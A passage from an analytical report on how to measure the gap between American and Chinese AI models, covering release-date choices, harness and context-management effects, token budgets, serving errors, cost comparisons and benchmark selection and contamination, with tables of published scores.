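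Such leads are more likely on a single benchmark. The lag on one skill can be much shorter than the overall lag, and T is longer because many launches bring no improvement on a given test or have no published score for it. This helps explain K2 Thinking's lead over GPT-5 on BrowseComp, but it does much less to explain K3's narrow lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out for only a week. Either K3 was about as good at browsing as Sol, or Sol was older than its release date suggests.

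### The dates in a model's life

An analyst can date a model by any of these events:

- **Training finished:** the developer has a complete model, though it may go on adjusting it.
- **Internal use:** the developer's staff start to work with the model.
- **Restricted release:** selected customers or partners get access.
- **Public release:** anyone can use the model, usually for a fee.
- **Weights published:** anyone can download the model and run it.

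Many models skip a stage, and some developers publish a model's scores long before they release it. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Epoch AI's database lists both dates in separate columns.

The dates for a single model can be far apart. Claude Mythos Preview's system card says that wide use inside Anthropic began on 24 February 2026, after staff had reviewed an early version for 24 hours. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that gave selected organisations access for defensive cybersecurity. Many of these partners had already used it for several weeks, so the restricted release also began before the announcement. Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

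scaling01 uses 7 April as the date when America reached this level, rather than 24 February, when staff began using an early version of the model. It chose the later date because the scores in the system card come from the final version unless Anthropic notes otherwise, and because the internal dates of the other models are unknown.

The choice of starting point changes the result by up to two months. scaling01 converted Anthropic's results into a score of about 161 on Epoch AI's index and projected that a Chinese model would reach it on 7 March 2027. The forward-looking lag (the time the follower needs to match the leader) is 11 months from the April announcement or 12.4 months from the first internal use. An analyst who counts only public models would start from GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.29 and came out on 23 April, and get 10.4 months.

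The US government interrupted the public release of **Claude Fable 5**. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

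Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days offline.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Fable 5 was about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2 across Artificial Analysis' tests, but nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 on the day of the announcement. The order's effect on the gap between the countries depends on the index. It made almost no difference on Epoch AI's index, because GPT-5.5 Pro was still available and scored 0.29 points higher than Fable 5.

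**GPT-5.6 Sol** has two possible release dates. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered it to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), then opened it to the public on 9 July. K3 came out 20 days after the first date and 7 days after the second.

**Kimi K3** also has two dates: Moonshot opened its service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes the later event. For a company that wants to run K3 on its own computers, the relevant date is 27 July.

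Such a company may care more about open-weight models than about countries, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. That figure does not measure China's lag, because some of the best Chinese models are closed, including Qwen3.7-Max, which had the highest score of any Chinese model in the table above.

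### How delays change the measured lag

Suppose the leader reaches a certain level of ability at month 0 and the follower reaches it C months later. The leader holds its model back for d₁ months, so it releases at month d₁. The follower holds its own back for d₂ months and releases at month C + d₂. Subtracting one release date from the other gives

lag between releases = C + d₂ − d₁,

or the lag in capability, plus the follower's delay before release, minus the leader's delay.

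Release dates give the correct lag in capability only if both developers wait equally long between finishing a model and releasing it. If the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and the follower finishes an equally good model in August and releases it in September, the follower is seven months behind in capability. But the releases are only four months apart, because the leader waited four months and the follower waited one.

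Longer release delays for the leader can also make the follower seem to catch up without improving any faster. If safety tests or a government review make the leader wait three months longer, the public gap shrinks by three months. This also changes the release calculation, because L is the lag between releases. If both developers release their models immediately, a follower four months behind in capability can never come first against a leader that releases every three months. If the leader waits three months and the follower waits one, the lag between releases falls to two months, and the follower comes first a third of the time.

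**American delays.** The 2026 evidence shows delays of weeks to months before release, but gives few exact dates. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes weeks or months of internal testing and use as normal at frontier companies. The longest well-known delay ended in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 after having it for six months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives that figure and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release.

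Government involvement has lengthened some of these delays. Sol's limited preview delayed public access by 13 days. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the arrangement that developed after Mythos as a de facto system of advance approval for frontier models.

**Chinese delays.** The evidence on how long Chinese companies hold their models is thinner and mostly indirect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they tend to rush models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often hold theirs for months. Its author therefore adds a personal estimate of about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month capability lag, for a total of about nine. Mythos Preview was used internally for 42 days before its announcement, which makes the two months plausible, but Mythos is an unusual case, and a similar delay in China would cancel out the adjustment.

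Z.ai has postponed releases because it lacks chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The shortage could add to the lag in capability by slowing training, or it could delay the release of a finished model by leaving Z.ai with too few chips to serve it to customers. Beijing could add another delay by requiring approval for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos, which would widen the gap between publicly released models.

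scaling01 suspects that American delays explain much of K3's apparent success. On this account OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the rules for releasing them were uncertain, and K3 caught up only with what the public could use. The later releases partly support this. Anthropic published Opus 5 eight days after K3, so it almost certainly had a nearly finished version on the day K3 came out. But Opus 5's best single-agent score on BrowseComp was slightly below K3's, so on that test the model Anthropic had in reserve would not have changed the order.

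The terms of the formula can also affect each other. Chinese developers learn from American models once these are public, by training on their outputs, copying methods or buying the same training data later at lower prices. ChinaTalk supposes that this help is worth about six months of progress. If American companies delay every release by another six months, the lag between releases at first shrinks by six months. But Chinese developers also have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, so their lag in capability grows. ChinaTalk concludes that longer release delays would probably preserve the real American lead and might widen it.

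### Whether unreleased models should count

Buyers have little reason to compare unreleased models, since a hospital or a software company cannot use a model that only Anthropic's staff can access. Public models are also easier to check, because any evaluator can run them with its own harness. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

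An unreleased model may be only an experiment. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that did noticeably better than earlier models on many internal tasks. The company said it was one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Counting Model 2 for the United States while Chinese experiments stay secret would bias the comparison towards the country whose companies disclose more.

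Judgements of national lead are different, because a model can matter a great deal before its public release. By the day of its announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. Developers can also use their best internal models to build the next ones. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, public models will become a worse guide to what each country can do.

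The size of the lead also matters in arguments about regulation. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. His argument concerns the lead in capability, so applying it to the four-month lag between releases in the example above would leave out three of the seven months.

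Even after releasing a model, a company can have a stronger version internally. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, but Anthropic lifted them for Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the right model for comparing what the public can buy, while Mythos 5 is better for comparing the two countries' abilities in offensive cybersecurity. However, few outsiders can test Mythos 5.

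Both counts are legitimate, and an analyst with enough data can give both. Mixing them is a mistake, for instance by dating American models from internal use and Chinese ones from public release. By the delay formula, that adds the whole Chinese delay to the lag in capability without subtracting the American delay.

### Stating the choice

Anyone who publishes a gap between countries should state the date of the comparison, which kinds of model count (public, restricted or unreleased) and which event sets each model's date, and should apply the same choices to both countries. If only one country's developers disclose an event, such as the start of internal use, the analyst should date every model by public release and report the estimated difference in release delays separately. Epoch AI could then state its average as: "Among public models dated by public release, Chinese models have trailed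 American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Longer American delays before release may add about two months to the gap."

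## Giving every model the same tools, budget and settings

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, depending on its tools, budget and settings. *LiteResearcher* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-4.6 at 45.1% on BrowseComp. The leaderboard site Wizwand also lists it at 45.1% in *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, but at 34.9% in *Agentic Web Interaction on BrowseComp-EN (test)*.

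GLM-4.6 scores 45.1% in the first list and 34.9% in the second, while GPT-5 scores 54.9% and 61.5%. The American lead is therefore 9.8 points in one list and 26.6 in the other. A stricter test cannot explain the difference, because GPT-5's score rose while GLM-4.6's fell. The scoring rule doesn't explain it either, since one list averages three runs and the other counts single attempts, which gives the same result on average. OpenAI published the 54.9% score for GPT-5, so the first list probably combines developers' own figures, each from a different set-up. Neither list gives the search engine, token budget or context management behind its scores, so readers cannot tell which of these lowered GLM-4.6's score by ten points.

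### Search engine and page reader

Developers who test agents on the live web choose their own search engines, and the pages change from day to day. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to avoid these differences by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents.

To build BrowseComp-Plus, researchers first gave OpenAI's o3 the BrowseComp questions with their answers and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. They dropped a question if o3 found no evidence or if they could not download one of the pages, which left 1,005 of the 1,266. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and searching for what was missing, and 830 questions passed. To make the search difficult, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for those. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

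With the documents fixed, an evaluator can change either the search engine or the model and keep the other the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches documents to queries by meaning.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
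| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 |

Every model scored higher with the neural search engine than with BM25, but the gains differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4 with BM25 and 7.5 points behind it with the neural engine. An evaluator who tested with only one engine would have ranked these two models differently depending on which engine they chose.

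The fixed collection also lets researchers see why a model fails. When Chen and colleagues gave the models all the relevant documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions and the Chinese model Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. The gap shrank from 25 points to 10, so most of the original gap came from searching. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, while GPT-5 made about 22.

In these tests the agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. Adding a tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B rarely used the tool, so its score rose only from 10.4% to 11.7%.

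BrowseComp-Plus leaves out a third of the original BrowseComp questions, mostly ones whose evidence was hard to collect, so its scores are not comparable with ordinary BrowseComp scores. Its document collection is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues expanded it to 9.8 million documents and reached the same conclusions about models and search engines, but they tested only two weak models on the larger collection. *CORE* (2026) uses a version with 553 million documents.

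Developers still tend to test their strongest models on the live web. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, gives BrowseComp-Plus scores for models with up to 36 billion parameters, but it compares the largest Jais model with its frontier rivals on BrowseComp, which uses the live web. The report warns that the BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable because the harness differs between models.

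### The harness

According to Epoch AI, the harness affects a test's result more than any other setup choice. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) has results for four models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in two harnesses, Terminus-2 and Anthropic's Claude Code:

| Model | Country | Terminus-2 | Claude Code |
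|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| GLM-5 | China | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 39.3% | 46.4% |

DeepSeek V3.2 is 20 points behind Opus 4.5 in the Terminus-2 harness and 11.5 points behind in Claude Code. It is slightly behind GLM-4.7 in Terminus-2 but well ahead of it in Claude Code.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among American models. The study ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so using either harness for every model would have favoured one of the two companies.

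### Context management

An agent that searches for a long time fills its context, the text that the model can take in at once. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports DeepSeek's tests of two ways to handle this. When the context is 80% full, the harness either summarises the history (compaction) or deletes every earlier tool call and result ("discard-all"). DeepSeek V3.2 scored 60.2% on BrowseComp with compaction and 67.6% with discard-all.

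Z.ai's *GLM-5* report has scores with and without context management for most of the models it compares:

| Model | Country | Without | With | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | China | 62.0% | 75.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 60.6% | 74.9% | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 51.4% | 67.6% | 16.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 52.0% | 67.5% | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | – | 65.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 37.8% | 59.2% | 21.4 |
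| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 37.0% | 57.8% | 20.8 |

DeepSeek V3.2 leads Opus 4.5 by 14.4 points when neither uses context management and by 9.8 when both do. Comparing DeepSeek's higher score with Opus's lower one would give a lead of 30.6 points, mostly because the two settings differ.

GLM-5's own score in the "without" column seems to include the gain from keeping only the five most recent tool results. Elsewhere in the report, Z.ai says this method raised GLM-5's score from 55.3% to 62.0%. If the column is meant to exclude such methods, GLM-5's score there should be 55.3%, which would put it behind Kimi K2.5. The 75.9% comes from combining this method with discard-all.

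Part of the gain comes from taking more steps. On 200 BrowseComp questions, the model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) scored 57.0% with summaries, in an average of 131 steps, and 66.0% with discard-all, in an average of 302. The report likens discard-all to pass@k because each reset gives the model another try at the question. Unlike in pass@k, the model has to judge when it has found the right answer.

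The gain also depends on the test. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), discard-all plus a check of the final answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14.0 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on the harder LoHoSearch benchmark. A model with a long enough context may gain little. Kimi K3, for example, gained 0.8 points on BrowseComp in Moonshot's launch tests.

### Token budgets, reasoning effort and teams of agents

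A larger token budget doesn't help every model. When Anthropic raised the limit on BrowseComp from one million to ten million tokens per question, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 improved, mainly on very hard questions, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. A low limit for everyone can therefore hide a stronger model's advantage. Anthropic also compared models at equal average token use, and Opus 4.6 was still 20 points ahead of Opus 4.5.

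Most developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it acts. On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B scored 24.9% at low reasoning effort and 42.9% at high effort with the same neural search engine. It searched about eight times as often at high effort.

More reasoning doesn't always help, however. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort brought no improvement in 21. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with thinking mode off because the model did better that way.

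The names of reasoning settings are not comparable across models. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, "high" meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning for Claude models. OpenAI does not publish the equivalent figure for its models. Setting every model to "high" may therefore give them different amounts of reasoning.

Using several agents changes the budget too. Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 86.57% as a team, a difference of about 36 questions. The single agent had a limit of ten million tokens and summarised its context every 50,000 tokens. In the team, a coordinating agent with a limit of one million tokens could not search and gave the work to other agents, each with a 200,000-token context. Because these limits also differed, the 2.8-point gain can't be attributed to the number of agents alone.

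### The prompt

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the choice of prompt can affect benchmark scores. On three mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

With the prompt, GLM-5.2 ranked second, third and last of five models on the three tests. If its rivals' scores had stayed the same, a 5% drop would have put it last on all three. The top scores were so close that a few lines of instructions could change the order.

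Developers adjust prompts for agentic tests as well. Z.ai wrote a tailored instruction for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified. It also made a small change to the prompt for two parts of τ²-Bench, where simulated customers were ending conversations too early. Such changes can fix a fault in a test, but they distort a comparison if only one model benefits.

### How the model is served

Evaluators access closed models through the developer's own service. They can run open-weight models themselves or use one of many hosting companies, and either option can introduce errors.

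Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers off early, returned empty ones or rejected requests when busy. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss-120B, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts also did worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so tests run in the first days after a launch can make China look further behind than it is.

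Even the format of the requests can affect a model's score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use for all models. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

The computer a coding agent works on is another source of error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness and tasks but six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended resources strictly enforced.

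Raising the resource limits to three times the recommended level cut crashes from 5.8% of attempts to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain. Raising the limits further increased the score by almost 4 points, because the agent could install large software packages and run heavier programs. On SWE-bench, providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Kimi K3 leads Claude Fable 5 by only 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the two scores come from different harnesses. Scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

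### CAISI's procedure

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how an evaluator can control most of these conditions:

1. **Serving.** CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, avoiding outside hosts. It used a compressed version with 8-bit numbers, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. It tested the American models through cloud services.
2. **Settings.** CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings, including the system prompt, context length and maximum thinking.
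3. **Check.** Before trusting its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026.
4. **Harness.** The agentic tests used the simple ReAct agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
5. **Budget.** Each model had 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and one million on two other benchmarks, PortBench (software) and CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity).

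Because the harness sends the whole history back at every step, the model reads the same text many times. CAISI's formula gives this repeated text little weight:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 tokens of new text, and the repeated history brings its total input to 5 million. The weighted total is 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000, about half of the SWE-bench Verified budget. A plain count would give 5.1 million tokens, nearly all of them repeated history.

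CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public versions may do worse on some tasks.

The check is the weakest part of the procedure because GPQA-Diamond and AIME are question-and-answer tests. Reproducing Z.ai's scores on them showed that GLM-5.2 was running properly, but not that the simple ReAct agent got the best out of it on long tasks with tools. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and token budget. If the agent limits some models' performance more than others', the measured gap between countries will be wrong even though every model ran under the same conditions.

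### One common harness or each model's best

Evaluators disagree about how to handle this problem. If every model runs in the same harness, a difference in scores can't come from one developer having better software. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test. It runs its own evaluations in Inspect, with consistent, documented settings.

A common harness can underestimate models that work better in another one, which is the argument for testing each model in its best harness. Kapoor and colleagues found that a specialised harness did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Customers also use products such as Claude Code, so results from a bare test agent may be a poor guide to what they can get done.

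The best known setup for a model depends on how much effort someone has put into finding it. A developer may spend months improving the harness for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's. UK AISI, a government body, did no special tuning for the open-weight models in its cyber tests and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

A common harness is better for comparing the models themselves, while the best available harness is better for estimating the most that each country's systems can do. If the budget allows, an evaluator should run both, with the same amount of tuning for each model, and check whether the ranking changes. In Z.ai's Terminal-Bench results, Opus 4.5 was ahead of all three Chinese models in both harnesses, but the size of its lead over DeepSeek V3.2 depended on the harness.

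### Equal tokens or equal money

The same number of tokens can cost users very different amounts, because token prices differ enormously between models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost per task for pairs of models with similar results on its shorter cyber tasks, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Cost per solved task | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
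|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | About $85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |

GLM-5.2 cost 60% less than Opus 4.6 per solved task, and V4 Pro cost 98% less than Opus 4.5. For the price of one long Opus run, a user could buy about 185 million GLM-5.2 tokens or 7 billion V4 Pro tokens. A comparison at equal cost would therefore let the Chinese models work much longer or try many more times.

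It is uncertain how much that would help. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of a long simulated attack and then stalled, and more tokens may not fix that. The cost per solved task leaves out every task that one model failed, and failed attempts cost money too. A buyer would learn more from the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI calculated its figures from developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

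The choice of American model for comparison matters at least as much. For V4 Pro, CAISI looked for American models that were neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The large saving compared with Opus 4.5 is therefore due to both Anthropic's high prices and DeepSeek's low ones.

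CAISI used these prices per million tokens:

| Type of token | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, stored by the provider | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for writing and rereading text, but more than twice as expensive for reading new text. In the weighted-token example, if all repeated text is billed at the stored price, the task costs $0.77 with V4 Pro and $0.96 with GPT-5.4 mini. If the agent reads one million tokens of new text instead of 200,000, and the output and repeated text stay the same, the task costs $2.16 with V4 Pro and $1.56 with GPT-5.4 mini. So which model is cheaper depends on the task. These costs also assume that both models use the same number of tokens, though one may need more.

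Prices also change faster than abilities. AISI calculated a cost of $1.19 for 100 million V4 Pro tokens. The same tokens would cost $1.45 even at CAISI's price for repeated input, so DeepSeek's price must have fallen between the two calculations. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, according to Kapoor and colleagues. A comparison at equal cost therefore needs to include token counts and the date of its prices, so that readers can recalculate it when prices change.

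## Choosing benchmarks and guarding against leaked answers

Even if every model runs under the same conditions, the evaluator still has to choose the tests, and that choice can decide how far ahead a country looks. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks on the model in the same month. V4 Pro was far behind on three of them, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. They are the first three in this table:

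| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% | 87% |
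| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% | 92% |

In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI wrote the benchmark and keeps it private, so DeepSeek could not have reported a score. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a set of tasks that only a few outsiders may have seen. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 points on average across the first three benchmarks and leads it by less than one point across the other six.

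The contrast doesn't prove that DeepSeek did anything unusual, such as training V4 Pro for well-known tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile. It is only 2 points behind Opus 4.6 on the last six benchmarks, but 19 points behind on PortBench and 14 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The last six benchmarks don't separate strong models from weaker ones well, whichever country the models come from.

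### Fixing the list in advance

An analyst who already has these nine results can make V4 Pro look good or bad by choosing which ones to report. V4 Pro is 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on the three tests that suit it best and 16 points behind on the three that suit it worst.

CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, which rules out this kind of selection. It also published all nine scores, including four on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. Readers can partly check the commitment, because CAISI had described five of the nine tests in its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It also used PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond again for GLM-5.2. A dated public list would be better evidence, but an evaluator could still choose tests on which it expects one side to do badly.

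The weight given to each test also affects the comparison. V4 Pro is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 in a simple average of the nine tests, but 7.7 points behind under CAISI's equal weighting of five subjects. Mathematics, where V4 Pro does well, makes up three of the nine tests but only one of the five subjects, while ARC-AGI-2 is a subject on its own. These averages only illustrate the effect, because CAISI's actual estimate comes from a statistical model. An evaluator should fix both the tests and their weights in advance.

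### Public and private tests

In *how far behind are open models* (2026), Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and colleagues compared public and private tests more broadly, using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose tasks the evaluators do not publish. Their data and code are on GitHub.

For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of scores, usually five points apart. They then measured the time between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so each of those scores counts as a gap of 4.3 months. They dropped a score if the benchmark lacked results for a model that would probably have changed the gap, which left about 110 gaps.

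Open-weight models were 4–6 months behind closed ones on the public tests and 8–10 months behind on the private ones. Hindustan Times reported these as figures for Chinese models, although the main analysis was not limited to Chinese models. When Ihle and colleagues reran it with only Chinese open-weight models, the results were almost the same from July 2024 onwards. The figures are therefore reasonable estimates for Chinese open-weight models, but they leave out closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

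Several problems could make the private gap look too large:

- Evaluators who want to keep their tasks secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which can lower the scores.
- OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and developers of closed models may have seen ARC-AGI tasks when the tests ran through their services.
- Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a score early by luck.

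The public and private benchmarks also test different skills. All three benchmarks that Ihle and colleagues classify as reasoning are private, so it is hard to tell whether Chinese models do worse on them because the tasks are private or because they test reasoning. Ihle and colleagues think privacy matters more. A cleaner test would compare public and private tasks of the same kind, which is possible with SWE-Bench Pro because some of its tasks are private.

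Only three of the nine public benchmarks have scores from a single independent evaluator that used the same settings for every model. That makes "twice as large" a rough estimate, though a larger gap on private tests is still plausible. None of the 17 benchmarks tests web browsing, so the estimate may not apply to BrowseComp.

Later results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. According to Hindustan Times, the model was about seven months behind on WeirdML, Ihle's private test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, a private test of common sense. But it beat GPT-5.5 on a test of office work that Artificial Analysis released six days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, so Z.ai could not have trained the model for that test.

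### Fresh questions as a test of memory

New questions can serve much the same purpose as private ones, because a model cannot have learned the answers in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduces 335 browsing questions, each of which depends on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was written. The researchers, who work in China, ran eleven models on these questions and two older benchmarks with the same tools and limits, averaging four attempts per question.

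In a test of whether the new questions were simply harder, people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

| Model | Country | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | China | 77.3 | 41.5 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 72.1 | 43.2 | 75.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 69.3 | 41.4 | 78.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 68.0 | 33.9 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 67.0 | 40.0 | 74.8 |
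| Kimi K2.6 | China | 62.4 | 31.7 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 61.4 | 38.3 | 74.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 60.6 | 30.5 | 62.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | 60.4 | 28.0 | 66.1 |
| GLM-5.0 | China | 59.0 | 28.5 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 51.4 | 37.6 | 65.0 |
| *Average, three US models* | | 69.5 | 41.5 | 76.1 |
| *Average, eight Chinese models* | | 62.6 | 33.8 | 70.5 |

Models rank differently on LiveBrowseComp, which uses fresh questions, than on BrowseComp. China's Seed 2.0 leads GPT-5.4 by 5.2 points on BrowseComp but trails it by 1.7 on LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek V3.2 rises from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp.

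But the American models lost 28 points on average and the Chinese models lost 29, so the Chinese models as a group did not depend more on knowledge from training. These averages do not measure the gap between the two frontiers, because the Chinese group includes several older models.

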